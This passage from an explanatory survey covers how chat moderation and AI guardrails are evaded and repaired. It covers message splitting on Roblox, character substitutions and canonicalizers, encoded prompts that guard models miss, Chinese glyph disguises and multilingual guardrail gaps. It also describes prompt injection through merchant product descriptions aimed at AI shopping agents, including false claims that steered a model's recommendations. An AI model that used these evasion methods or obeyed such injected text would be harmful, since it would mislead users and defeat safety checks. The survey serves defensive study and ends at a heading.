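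Kaushik and Hasan therefore treat their findings as a lower bound on how common unsafe chat is. However, their definition of unsafe is broad. They instructed the model to flag mild swearing and any talk of sexuality, as well as threats and grooming (winning a child's trust to exploit them).

The researchers then read samples from each category until five rounds in a row turned up no new pattern. Of the 440 blocks they read, they confirmed 322 as unsafe. Grooming, sexual content, bullying, threats, talk of self-harm and requests for personal information had all stayed visible. Stopping when nothing new appears is a reasonable way to find which kinds of message get through, but it gives no estimate of how often they do.

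### Splitting a message after a block

To study evasion, the researchers searched the text for the runs of hash signs left by the filter and listed the users with at least seven masked messages. From this list they chose users from every game, with high, medium and low shares of masked messages, and read everything each of them had written. They stopped after 94 users and 12,612 messages, when adding more users no longer revealed new techniques.

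The behaviour observed most often was splitting, in which a user resent a masked message in pieces over the next few lines. The hash signs that replace blocked words make this easier because they show the sender which words triggered the filter. No single line contains the blocked text, but other players see the lines one below another and read them as one message. Masking only part of a message also often failed, because readers could guess the missing word from the surrounding lines.

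A semantic classifier doesn't solve the problem of split messages if it also checks one line at a time. Kaushik and Hasan noticed that Roblox sometimes masked a whole phrase rather than single words, and took this as a sign that the filter already used AI as well as keywords. The filter still let split messages through. Some grooming gets past in the same way, but over a longer period. Questions about someone's age, where they live and which other apps they use can each look ordinary alone but be alarming in sequence.

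The same users also reworded blocked messages, misspelt words, used abbreviations and code words, replaced letters with digits or symbols, and tried one variant after another to learn what the filter allowed.

These 94 people were selected for their persistence, so the audit can't show how a typical player reacts to a block. It also doesn't cover private servers and can't show what happened to the users afterwards. According to Roblox's *Safety tools*, people who repeatedly trigger the filter receive a warning, and further violations lead to temporary blocks, suspensions or bans, but a recording of the chat window wouldn't show any of these penalties.

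Roblox has also restricted who can chat with whom since the recordings were made. It told Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in 2026 that since January all users must pass a facial age check before they can chat, and that it limits most conversations to people of similar age. These rules reduce contact between children and unknown adults, but they don't affect whether a split message gets past the filter.

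### Roblox's classifier for personal information

Roblox has published more about its PII Classifier than about the rest of its filter. PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as a phone number or the name of an account on another platform. Roblox blocks users from sharing this information by default because some people use it to lure children to places with less supervision. It began using the classifier in late 2024 and released it publicly in November 2025.

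Existing tools mostly relied on named-entity recognition, which labels the names, numbers and addresses in a text. Like a pattern rule, this works only if the item appears in a recognisable form, but Roblox found that people respelled their account names or hinted at a platform without naming it. A request for personal information may also contain no personal information itself. ROOST, an organisation that shares open-source safety tools, gives the example of asking someone which school they go to. The PII Classifier therefore scores a snippet of a user's chat on whether the user is asking for personal information or giving it away.

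Roblox trained the classifier partly on the behaviour that the audit describes. It collected messages from users whom the filter had flagged in some conversations but not in the ones that followed, because the later messages were more likely to contain wording that had evaded the filter. Moderators and language models also tried to get messages past the classifier, and Roblox added the ones it missed to the training data. Roblox generated artificial chats to cover rarer cases, such as email addresses and lesser-known platforms.

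On an internal test set of English chat, the classifier had a recall of 98% with a false positive rate of 1%. Its F1 on Roblox's English data was 94%, but Roblox reported much lower scores for other data on the model card, the document that accompanies a published model. In August 2026, Roblox released a second version through ROOST, together with a public benchmark. These are the F1 scores that Roblox has published for the two versions:

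| Test set | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox chat in English, 2025 | 94.3% | not reported |
| Roblox chat in all languages, 2025 | 83.1% | not reported |
| Outside dataset from Kaggle | 45.5% | not reported |
| Roblox's newer internal set, 2026 | 63.4% | 90.5% |
| Public benchmark, 2026 | 64.7% | 88.8% |

The Kaggle score is low at least partly because that dataset marks the personal data itself, while the classifier looks for attempts to exchange it in conversation. Even so, anyone who wants to use the classifier on text unlike Roblox chat should test it first.

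Version 2 evaluates each message together with the surrounding conversation, including other people's messages, so it can detect an exchange in which two people each supply part of the information. Its input holds up to 512 tokens. When a conversation is longer, the software drops the oldest lines, much as an overlap window does with a streamed answer.

It is unclear how much the context from other speakers' lines helps. In the 2026 tests, Roblox gave version 1 only the lines from the user being checked, but gave version 2 other speakers' lines as well. Roblox reports that version 2 still does better when both receive the same limited text, but doesn't publish the figure. So some of the improvement must come from better training.

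The public benchmark lets outsiders compare classifiers, but Roblox designed it around the evasion techniques that its own classifier is supposed to catch. The benchmark's chats are synthetic and in English, according to WN Hub's *Roblox has released three of its artificial intelligence safety tools*.

Version 2 covers 189 languages, up from 17, but a classifier may not be reliable in every language it covers. In September 2025, Roblox switched off chat in Arabic-speaking countries of the Middle East after talks with regulators. Its chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, said in The National's *Roblox expands child safety controls but Middle East chat remains off* (2026) that the company needs models that understand colloquial Arabic as children speak it. *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026) reports that chat was still off in the United Arab Emirates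 in late November.

### Why 98% recall is compatible with the audit

Roblox's 98% is compatible with the audit's long list of failures because the two measure different things. The 98% applies only to personal information in English, whereas much of what the audit found was bullying, sexual content or swearing, which the PII Classifier isn't meant to catch. The dates also differ. Roblox introduced the classifier in late 2024 and kept improving it, so some of the audit's recordings may predate it and others may come from its first months.

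The audit could not have produced a recall figure of its own either, because that would require knowing how many harmful messages people tried to send and how many of those the filter stopped. The recordings contain 88,273 lines with masked text, about 4% of the total, but the original words are missing, so nobody outside Roblox can tell how many of those lines should have been masked.

High recall also leaves many misses on a platform this large. Roblox users send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. If one in 1,000 were an attempt to share or obtain personal information, a filter with 98% recall would miss about 122,000 of them daily. A researcher who recorded enough chat would find many of these misses. At the same volume, a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 61 million messages a day.

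Retries widen the gap further. If a player makes 50 attempts to send a phone number and the filter blocks 49, its recall on those messages is 98%, but the other person still gets the number. Roblox counts messages, whereas the audit was based on what eventually appeared on screen, so both accounts could be true of the same chat.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April, OpenAI (2026) released a related model called Privacy Filter. It labels each token of a text as ordinary or as part of one of eight kinds of private information, such as a phone number, an address or a password, so that another program can remove the private parts. OpenAI intends it for cleaning documents, support transcripts and training data. It has 1.5 billion parameters, of which 50 million are active at a time, and is small enough to run on a laptop.

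On the benchmark PII-Masking-300k, Privacy Filter had a precision of 94% and a recall of 98%. OpenAI also had language models write sentences in which the private information appeared in awkward formats, and these results were much weaker:

| Change to the text | Examples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters or emoji | 247 | 82% | 91% |
| Line breaks | 219 | 45% | 81% |
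| Phonetic alphabet | 115 | 27% | 69% |
| Digits written as words | 156 | 72% | 67% |
| Unusual spacing | 270 | 70% | 63% |

The sentences differ from those in the benchmark, so the disguise may not account for the whole drop. But recall also varies widely among the disguises, and spacing lowers it far more than look-alike characters do.

Privacy Filter's 81% recall on text with line breaks probably overstates how well it would catch split chat messages. In OpenAI's test, the model received all the pieces at once, whereas a chat filter that checks each line on arrival would receive only one at a time. Precision was also low, because the model sometimes flagged fragments as private but gave them the wrong label. For example, when line breaks split a web address that contained someone's name, it labelled parts of the address as a person.

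Another OpenAI test comes closer to showing how reading lines separately weakens a filter. The researchers wrote short texts in which a clue such as "my home landline number" came before the private information, came after it, or was missing. Privacy Filter found 92% of phone numbers when the clue came first, 57% when it came afterwards, and 32% when there was no clue. If a chat user writes the clue on one line and the number on the next, a line-by-line filter checks the number without the clue.

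Giving the model more text doesn't fully solve the problem of split messages. Privacy Filter can take in 128,000 tokens, but when a text introduced a code name for an account number and revealed the number much later, recall fell as the distance between the two grew. OpenAI suspects that the training data contained too few such examples.

In Roblox's 2026 comparison, OpenAI's Privacy Filter had an F1 of 58% on the public benchmark, against 89% for version 2 of Roblox's PII Classifier. The comparison favours Roblox's model because Privacy Filter received only one speaker's text and isn't designed to flag a question that contains no private information. OpenAI warns against treating Privacy Filter as a safety guarantee.

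### What better chat filtering would cost

Kaushik and Hasan recommend that Roblox combine exact rules with language models, judge conversations instead of single messages, watch repeat offenders more closely, and improve its system for reporting users. They did not test any of these measures, so the case for them depends on the failures they observed and any other evidence.

Combining rules with models takes the least effort of these changes, and Roblox already does it. Kaufman described three layers to The National: pattern matching for harmful words and phrases, a classifier trained on past chat and user reports, and large language models that assess intent over time. Roblox also updates its filters several times a day. Kaushik and Hasan argue that regular expressions and approximate matching, backed by a current list of slang, might catch altered spellings better and faster than a language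 model, which could then be used mainly to detect grooming. This is plausible for spellings that many people reuse, but it wouldn't help with a new code word or a message in which every line is harmless. Approximate matching also risks false matches on short words, since "cat" is one letter away from "car", "hat" and "cut".

Judging conversations instead of single lines addresses the audit's main finding directly, but takes more computation. A model that rereads the last 50 lines whenever someone sends a new one processes 50 times as much text as a model that reads only the new line. Roblox's PII Classifier already handles more than 200,000 queries a second at peak and answers 90% of them within a tenth of a second. Kaushik and Hasan warn that monitoring every conversation continuously could be unsustainable with millions of users, but they don't estimate the cost.

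Checking a short window of chat lines, at least, seems practical with Version 2 of the PII Classifier. The classifier is much smaller than the language model used in the audit, and it returns scores without writing any text. In the setup that Roblox published, the software pads every input to 512 tokens, so a one-word message takes as much computation as a full window. Filling that space with earlier lines therefore adds little to the computation.

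However, a short window covers very little time in a busy game. The researchers' hand-transcribed sample contained 10,731 messages from two hours of video, or about 50 lines every half minute. A 512-token window also holds about 50 lines if a line averages ten tokens. If the window includes everyone on the server, a sender could keep two halves of a message out of the same window by waiting a minute between them. The audit's own 50-line blocks have this weakness, which matters most for grooming because grooming develops slowly.

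An operator can partly close this gap by also storing the last few lines from each sender and checking them joined together. This takes little computation if the check is a pattern match, and it would find a split word no matter how many other players had written in between. It would not find a word that two people had spelled out together, so the operator would still need the shared window.

Focusing on repeat offenders can limit the cost. Kaushik and Hasan found that a small number of users sent most of the masked messages, and they propose reserving a slower, better model, perhaps with human help, for users who pass a certain number of blocks. If that model cost 100 times as much per message as the ordinary filter, running it on everything would multiply the bill by about 100, but running it on 1% of messages would only double it. Kaushik and Hasan also suggest carrying a user's record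 from game to game, so that someone blocked in one faces stricter checks in the next.

The weakness of this plan is that it begins only after the filter has caught someone several times. A person who approaches children politely and never triggers a block would face only the ordinary checks. The audit can't show how common such people are, because all 94 users in its sample had at least seven masked messages. A threshold based on blocks would also subject players to closer monitoring if the filter had repeatedly blocked them by mistake.

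Since late 2024, Roblox has run Sentinel, a system that doesn't depend on earlier blocks (Roblox, 2025). Sentinel captures chat in one-minute snapshots and scores each message by comparing it with two collections of examples, one from harmless users and one from confirmed cases of child endangerment. It then measures how a user's scores are distributed over time. A user with 95 harmless messages and five alarming ones may have the same average score as someone whose messages are all slightly unusual, so Sentinel measures skewness, which rises when a few high scores stand apart from the rest. It also corrects for the number of messages, so that players don't look dangerous merely because they write more. Sentinel passes suspicious cases to trained analysts rather than blocking anything itself.

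Human review is expensive, but only a small part of the chat reaches an analyst. In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and accounted for 35% of the cases Roblox detected. By August 2026, the share found through early detection had risen to nearly 70%, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. Both percentages include only cases Roblox found, so they don't show whether the number it missed rose or fell.

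## Undoing character substitutions before the check

The Roblox players in Kaushik and Hasan's audit split their messages and also replaced letters with digits and symbols. A filter can often reverse such replacements before it checks the text, and a semantic classifier needs this step too. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* that character-level changes often defeated the six guardrail classifiers they tested, although the second version of Protect AI's detector resisted them much better than the first.

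### Where Baszta misses hate speech

Baszta is a safety classifier for Polish text with 124 million parameters, made by the software company Billennium. It has a separate output for each of five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested it on HateCheck-PL, a set of 3,815 Polish test cases. The cases are sorted by the kind of language they contain, so that developers can see which kinds a classifier gets wrong.

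Baszta's hate output caught 54% of the hateful cases. Its weakest results included 30% for hate expressed only through a slur, 37% for implicit or emotional insults, and 41% for hateful words with spaces between their letters. It also wrongly flagged 39% to 52% of the cases that quote or mention hate speech to condemn it.

Spaces do so much damage because they split a word into single-letter tokens, a sequence that is rare in the classifier's training data. Górski and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to this kind of obfuscation and built a canonicalizer to undo it. Their breakdown only partly supports this diagnosis. Baszta did even worse on slurs and implicit insults, which contain no disguise that a program could remove, than on spaced-out words.

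### The steps of the canonicalizer

The canonicalizer runs before the classifier and requires no retraining. It applies four steps in order:

1. It replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with the Latin letters they resemble.
2. It repairs spacing, so that "c a t" becomes "cat".
3. It collapses repeated characters, so that "caaaat" becomes "cat".
4. It turns digits and symbols that stand for letters back into letters, so that "c4t" becomes "cat".

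The order of the steps matters. In "c a a a t", spaces separate the "a"s, so a program that looked for repeated letters before repairing the spacing would find none. Replacing look-alike characters first leaves only one alphabet for the later steps to handle.

The canonicalizer leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged, presumably because these steps would corrupt them. Collapsing repeated characters could turn 1000 into 10 and "www" into "w". Reading digits as letters would turn a house number into a meaningless syllable, and changing one character in an email address would make it a different address. The classifier would then be checking text that the user never wrote. But the exemption also means that a disguised word inside a web address stays disguised.

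### Results on 520 altered prompts

Górski and colleagues tested the canonicalizer on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful requests in Polish. They altered each request in six ways and ran Baszta on each version with and without the canonicalizer.

They report two measures, macro F1 and the flip rate. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The flip rate is the share of Baszta's decisions that differ from its decisions on the unaltered prompts. Baszta makes five yes-or-no decisions for each prompt, or 2,600 in all. On the unaltered prompts, its macro F1 was 0.496.

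| Alteration | Macro F1 without | Macro F1 with | Flip rate without | Flip rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Spaces between letters | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
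| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

On average, the canonicalizer recovered about three quarters of the lost macro F1 and reduced the number of changed decisions from about 226 to 79. When the text contained look-alike letters, it restored every original decision. Repeated letters caused the largest loss, of which it recovered 90%. It recovered only a little over half of the loss from the heavy combination.

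The row for missing accents doesn't change because the developers chose not to restore them. In Polish, "kat" is an executioner and "kąt" is an angle, so a program cannot determine from "kat" alone whether the writer left out an accent. Baszta already handles Polish without accents fairly well, so guessing would probably do more harm than good.

The reference score of 0.496 is low because the developers used thresholds suited to everyday operation, at which Baszta wrongly flags 5.5% of safe texts. With thresholds tuned to Gadzi Język, macro F1 rose to 0.700, but Baszta then flagged every safe text as crime. Testing the canonicalizer at the everyday setting was more useful.

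The flip rate is more dependable than macro F1 here because only four of the 520 prompts are labelled vulgar, so a single decision can noticeably change macro F1. If Baszta caught three of the four instead of two, with no false alarms, F1 for that category would rise from 0.67 to 0.86 and macro F1 by almost 0.04, twice the whole loss that look-alike letters caused. However, the flip rate doesn't distinguish decisions that changed from wrong to right from those that changed from right to wrong.

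Gadzi Język contains no safe prompts, so the test can't show whether the canonicalizer makes Baszta flag harmless text more often. The developers also give no new score for the spaced-out hate speech in HateCheck-PL, which had led them to build the canonicalizer. Removing the extra spaces should help, but probably not enough to catch nearly all of that hate speech, since Baszta caught only 54% of the hateful cases overall.

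### Alterations nobody planned for

Górski and colleagues describe their measurement as "a partly closed loop". They altered the prompts themselves and then reversed changes whose form they already knew. Baszta's training had also included three of the alterations (look-alikes, digits for letters and missing accents). The results therefore show that the canonicalizer works on disguises its developers can generate, but not how well it would work against people who adapt to it.

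An experiment by two Intel researchers, Khan and P (2026), gives an idea of how much such foreknowledge helps. In *Antares-Smaug*, they worked with Laya, a model that reads a text such as a support ticket and picks one of several labelled options. They wrote a cleaning program using only a fixed set of known alterations, and froze its code before testing it on 12 Unicode changes outside that set. They also wrote a broader cleaner, knowing the full list of test alterations.

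Without cleaning, the Unicode changes made one version of Laya lose 34.9% of the answers it had previously got right. The frozen cleaner, written without knowledge of the test, reduced the loss to 23.7%. The informed cleaner, written with that knowledge, reduced it to 1.5%. Neither cleaner changed Laya's average accuracy on unaltered text.

The gap is partly due to how general the rules were. For invisible characters, the frozen cleaner removes zero-width spaces, while the informed one removes every invisible formatting character and several other classes. The informed cleaner also applies NFKC, the Unicode form that converts wide and styled letters to plain ones. Developers who can't predict the next disguise can still write rules that cover whole classes of characters rather than the examples they have seen.

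General rules help only if they cover the kind of substitution used. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that look-alike letters defeated a detector of machine-written text 41% of the time in a test. NFKC made no difference because it doesn't convert letters from one alphabet to another. Converting the letters with a table of common look-alikes cut the figure to 2%.

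The evidence suggests that training a classifier on altered text can't replace canonicalization. When Khan and P trained Laya on texts with character noise, its losses from Unicode changes it hadn't seen in training fell by only 3.7 percentage points. Baszta had been trained on text with digits in place of letters, yet that alteration still lowered its macro F1 by 0.081.

The two methods can also interfere with each other. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated text whose developers at first cleaned both the training data and the incoming text. Cleaning the training data removed the altered examples the model could have learned from, so they now train on the raw text and clean only the text the finished detector checks.

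### What the AP2 scanner catches without a decoder

Letter-by-letter repairs don't help with text in an encoding such as Base64, because its characters don't each stand for one letter. A guard model may not be able to read such text either. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two openly available guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful prompts in a range of encodings. Neither model blocked more than two of the 100 when the prompts were written in true ciphers. A program therefore has to decode the text before the guard checks it.

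A text scanner for AI shopping agents shows when a filter starts to need a decoder. The agents use AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol), Google's system for letting software agents buy things for people. They read merchants' product descriptions, which a dishonest merchant can write to influence what they do. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) proposes a defence that mainly checks the purchase itself, for example whether the prices in the cart match those on display. The text scanner is a secondary layer, and it sometimes blocks harmless descriptions.

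The scanner uses regular expressions, a comparison with 22 harmless reference texts, and a search for suspicious features such as the name of a payment tool. Louck and colleagues checked whether it could detect forbidden instructions written in various ways, without first decoding them:

| Form of the text | Caught? | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes | Yes | None needed |
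| Invisible zero-width characters | Yes | None needed |
| Full-width letters | Yes | None needed |
| HTML entities | Yes | None needed |
| Text split across fields | In part | Join the pieces before checking |
| Base64 | No | Decode before checking |
| URL encoding | No | Decode before checking |

HTML entities are codes that a browser displays as characters, so `&#99;at` appears as "cat". URL encoding similarly represents characters in web addresses, where `%63at` stands for "cat". The scanner also caught instructions in six languages other than English and instructions inside code blocks or hidden comments.

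The scanner has no decoder, yet it catches HTML entities while missing URL encoding. The comparison with harmless texts may explain this. The scanner blocks a description that resembles none of them, so it may react to unusual characters without recovering the words. Louck and colleagues don't report which of the three checks caught which form.

They also list each result only as caught, missed or partly caught, without the number of attempts. The table shows which kinds of text the scanner can handle, but a tick in it is much weaker evidence than Baszta's flip rates, because an operator can't tell from it whether the scanner catches 60% or 99% of instructions written with look-alike characters.

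A merchant can split an instruction across a product's name, description and other fields, much as a chat user can split a message over several lines. The proposed remedy is to reassemble the fragments before checking them. This is easier than in a chat because all the fields belong to one listing, so there is no need to estimate how far back to scan.

### Decoding until nothing changes

One round of decoding isn't enough when a text has been encoded more than once. Louck and colleagues therefore propose to decode repeatedly and check the text at every stage:

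1. Check the text as it arrived.
2. Apply every available decoder to the parts it recognises.
3. Check the result.
4. If the text has changed, go back to step 2. If it hasn't, stop.

For example, `%2563at` is the word "cat" with its first letter URL-encoded twice. The first pass produces `%63at`, and the second produces "cat". A third pass leaves "cat" unchanged, so decoding stops. Mathematicians call such a result a fixed point. A filter that decoded only once would search `%63at` and miss the word.

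A filter should check the original text and the output of every stage, because a stage may decode text that was never encoded. For example, the word "cats" is valid Base64, but it decodes to three bytes that are not readable text. A filter that checked only those bytes would miss the word. The filter should also keep decoded text only if it is readable.

Such accidents are common because most Base64 symbols are ordinary letters. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail that looks for any four consecutive characters from the Base64 set, which almost every English sentence contains. Its developers acknowledge that legitimate prompts can contain the same patterns. Decoding takes less than a tenth of a millisecond per request.

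Repeated URL or Base64 decoding eventually stops because each pass makes the text shorter. Decompression can expand a small file to an enormous size, so an operator who includes it should limit both the number of passes and the size of the result, and decide in advance what to do with a text that reaches either limit.

Louck and colleagues did not build the repeated decoder or test any text with several layers of encoding. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), a study of AI agents, separately recommends repeated decoding.

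There is better evidence for decoding a single layer of encoding. Zhang, Feng and colleagues report that an earlier system, DecipherGuard, fixed much of guard models' weakness by decoding prompts before classifying them.

Fixed decoders handle only the encodings their programmers included. A language model could try to decode others, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Blind, Not Weak* that decoding with a model only partly closed the gap and sometimes removed the signal the guard relied on.

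### Damage to legitimate text

A rule that undoes a disguise in one language can garble ordinary words in another. If a program replaces all Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters, the Russian "роса" ("dew") becomes "poca", and a classifier trained on Russian receives a meaningless string. Khan and P's frozen cleaner avoids this by replacing Cyrillic letters only inside Latin words. This leaves Russian text unchanged, but it also misses any disguised word written entirely in Cyrillic letters.

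Stripping accents can also turn one word into another. The detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* strips them from every letter, which does little harm to English but would turn the Polish "kąt" into "kat". It also deletes all invisible formatting characters, some of which distinguish words in Persian. A filter for several languages must either use different rules for each language or apply its rules to a copy of the text and check the original as well.

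A larger table of look-alikes isn't always better, even for English, but it reversed more substitutions in one comparison. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested two tables on texts in which a program had substituted look-alike letters. The paper's own table, with 47 entries, reversed 62% of the substitutions. The Unicode Consortium's list, which has 1,861 entries that lead to basic Latin characters, reversed 98%.

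But the long list also changed 15% of the unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short one, and sometimes restored the wrong letter. For instance, it turned a look-alike of capital "I" into a lowercase "l". Across nine detectors of machine-written text, the long list recovered accuracy no better overall than the short one. The researchers recommend a table matched to the substitutions an operator expects. This helps keep errors down, but it makes the filter more dependent on the operator's ability to predict those substitutions.

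Cleaning can also protect innocent writers, who can unknowingly pick up invisible characters by copying text from a web page. These characters may push a classifier that has never seen them toward either label. When Shill and Nandi inserted them into text written by people, one detector wrongly identified 98.5% of it as machine-written. After cleaning, the rate was 1%.

### Spelling without meaning

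A canonicalizer can't undo a synonym swap, because the new word contains no disguised characters to convert back. Shill and Nandi's cleaner restored 97% of the documents with invisible characters byte for byte, but it restored none of the documents in which a program had replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased the text.

The AP2 scanner has the same weakness. Louck and colleagues let two language models reword forbidden instructions, see the scanner's verdict and try again. The models got 79% of the instructions for tampering with a shopping cart past the scanner, but only 17% of those for looking up another person's payment details. This is probably because a request for payment details has to mention things the scanner looks for, such as the payment tool or a second email address. A pattern remains useful even against paraphrase when the harmful text must contain a certain string.

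Some harmful text contains nothing to decode and no forbidden instruction. In another of their tests, the product description made a false claim, such as that the cheaper of two products had been discontinued. One of Google's Gemini models then recommended the more expensive product in 73% of cases. The claim was spelled normally, and an honest merchant might have written the same sentence. The researchers' solution was to stop judging the text and have the agent ask the user before choosing the more expensive product, unless the user had already set a budget.

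## Chinese characters and translated text

The repairs described so far mostly turn disguised text back into ordinary Latin letters. But a writer can also write in another script or another language. The filter then depends on a model that can interpret the text, and most guard models are trained mainly on English.

### Taking a Chinese character apart

Many Chinese characters consist of smaller parts that are characters themselves. For example, 加 ("to add") has 力 ("strength") on the left and 口 ("mouth") on the right. If someone writes the parts separately, as 力口, a Chinese reader can still recognise 加, much as an English reader may take "rn" for "m". The writer can also use カロ, two letters of the Japanese katakana script with nearly the same shapes. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the first change decomposition and the second cross-script substitution.

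A table of Latin look-alikes doesn't cover either change, and extending it to Chinese is difficult. NFKC leaves 力 and 口 as they are because both are ordinary characters. They can also appear side by side in an innocent sentence, so a program that always joined them would corrupt some legitimate text. A program that only converted the katakana to Chinese would still have two characters where the writer meant one. Choosing the right reading requires some understanding of the sentence.

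SinoGlyphBench tests whether language models have that understanding. Wang and colleagues took 980 texts from three collections of harmful and harmless Chinese and made several altered versions of each. In one version, they disguised only the words that decide how a moderator should judge the text, such as an insult; in another, only the surrounding words; and in a third, both.

### Checking that people can still read it

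The altered text had to stay readable for its message to get through. The researchers chose the substitutions by hand, then showed 572 altered characters, without context, to two people. These readers identified the original character 99.1% of the time, and at least one of them recognised each form. They identified 100% of cross-script forms and 99.08% of decomposed ones, but these percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 forms were cross-script.

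Two people also compared 200 pairs of texts altered in the two ways. They preferred the cross-script version in 148 pairs and the decomposed version in 20, and had no clear preference in the rest. Neither check measures how easily people read a whole sentence in which most characters are disguised.

### What the benchmark measures

The researchers asked 12 general-purpose language models to act as moderators and give each text one of four labels. "Hostile" means an attack on a social group and "abusive" any other attack, and both count as harmful. The other labels are "benign" and "context-dependent", for texts too unclear to judge. The benchmark has three main measures:

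- The harmful false negative rate is the share of harmful texts to which a model gives a harmless label or no usable answer.
- The harmful false positive rate is the share of the remaining texts that it labels as harmful.
- Conditioned accuracy covers only texts that the model labelled correctly before the disguise. It is the share of these that the model still labels correctly afterwards.

Conditioned accuracy leaves out the texts on which a model disagreed with the label before the text was altered. This is useful because the labels are disputable. Two people labelled all 980 texts, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers settled the differences afterwards, but the models matched the final labels only about half the time on unaltered text.

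### How the 12 models did

Wang and colleagues compared models' decisions on the same text before and after it was disguised, in 176,916 paired evaluations. The disguises raised the harmful false negative rate by 6.1 percentage points and the harmful false positive rate by 4.7. Of the decisions that were correct on the original text, 75.7% stayed correct after the disguise (conditioned accuracy).

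Overall accuracy fell by only five points, from about 50% to 45%. Losing a quarter of the correct decisions would alone have lowered it by about 12 points, but enough wrong decisions became right to raise it by roughly seven. Some of these changes may be ordinary instability in the models' answers.

Disguising only the decisive words reduced the models' conditioned accuracy, the share of originally correct decisions that stayed correct, to 77.3%. Disguising only the surrounding words reduced it to 81.6%, so the models lost 18% of their correct decisions even when every decisive word was in plain Chinese. Disguising both reduced it to 68.3% and raised the false negative rate on harmful texts by 12.5 points. The models also wrongly flagged more harmless texts, and their accuracy on these fell from 89% to 78%. Wang and colleagues warn moderators not to treat unusual writing as a sign of harm,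 since dialect and creative typography can look unusual too.

The next table gives conditioned accuracy for each model when both the decisive and the surrounding words were disguised. Each model received the texts either as characters or as pictures of those characters. The results cover a subset of 157 texts with equal room for changes in the decisive and the surrounding words.

| Model | Text, decomposed | Text, cross-script | Image, decomposed | Image, cross-script |
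|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98% | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95% | 85% | 93% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88% | 77% | 89% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 67% | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 63% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 67% | 71% | 76% |
| Intern-S2 Preview | 82% | 66% | 68% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 48% | 52% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 68% | 69% | 70% | 77% |
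| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 51% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 63% | 56% | 73% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 52% | 43% | 58% | 53% |

Each percentage covers only about 90 to 110 decisions, so gaps of a few points mean little. The gap between the best and the worst model is far too large to be due to chance. Model size doesn't explain that gap, because Intern-S1-Pro, with about a trillion parameters, did worse than Intern-S2 Preview, which has 35 billion.

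Among the ten models that accept images, showing the text as a picture raised average conditioned accuracy on cross-script text from 67% to 74% but lowered it on decomposed text from 76% to 70%. Pictures probably help with cross-script text because they show only the shape of カ, not the code that marks it as Japanese. With a decomposed character, the model still has to put the parts together, and it may also misread the picture.

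### Warning the model

The researchers also tried warning the models in the prompt that the text might contain deliberate disguises. This raised average conditioned accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.5 points, depending on the disguise and on whether the model received text or pictures. The effect varied widely between models. On text with every part disguised, GPT-5.5's score rose from 67% to 77% on cross-script characters, while Qwen3-VL's fell from 68% to 64% on decomposed ones.

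In a smaller test on the two Intern models, a general warning worked better on text than a prompt that also gave examples of altered characters. On decomposed text, the warning raised conditioned accuracy from 67% to 78%, and the prompt with examples raised it to 72%. Changing the font in the pictures helped in some combinations and hurt in others.

Each model also had to transcribe the characters and state the writer's intended message. In 25% of cases the model misread the characters, in 12% it read them but didn't recover the message, and in 33% it recovered the message but chose the wrong label. These shares depend on how closely the researchers required the texts to match. Much of the 33% probably wasn't caused by the disguise, since the models' answers also differed from about half the labels on plain text.

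### Why translation defeats a word list

A translated word such as the Spanish "gato" contains no disguise to undo, so an operator who relies on word lists needs one for each language, with inflected forms included. Polish has "kot", "kota", "kotem" and several other forms of the word for cat. Lists for different languages can also conflict. "Kat" means cat in Dutch and executioner in Polish, so a Dutch entry would also block the unrelated Polish word.

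A multilingual classifier needs no lists, but it needs examples of both harmful and harmless text in each language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard model for 46 languages, reports that a classifier trained only on English missed far more harmful prompts when they were translated. Adding translations of only the harmful examples taught the classifier to treat any non-Latin script as a warning sign, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty.

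Language models' own refusals have a related weakness. In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that safeguards failed more often in languages with little training data. More recent results are mixed. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 model configurations, many of them the same model at different settings. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with the earlier finding. But 22 configurations, including all 16 from the Grok family, were most vulnerable in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of harmful prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and failure to understand the prompt explained very little of the difference.

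### Guard models in different languages

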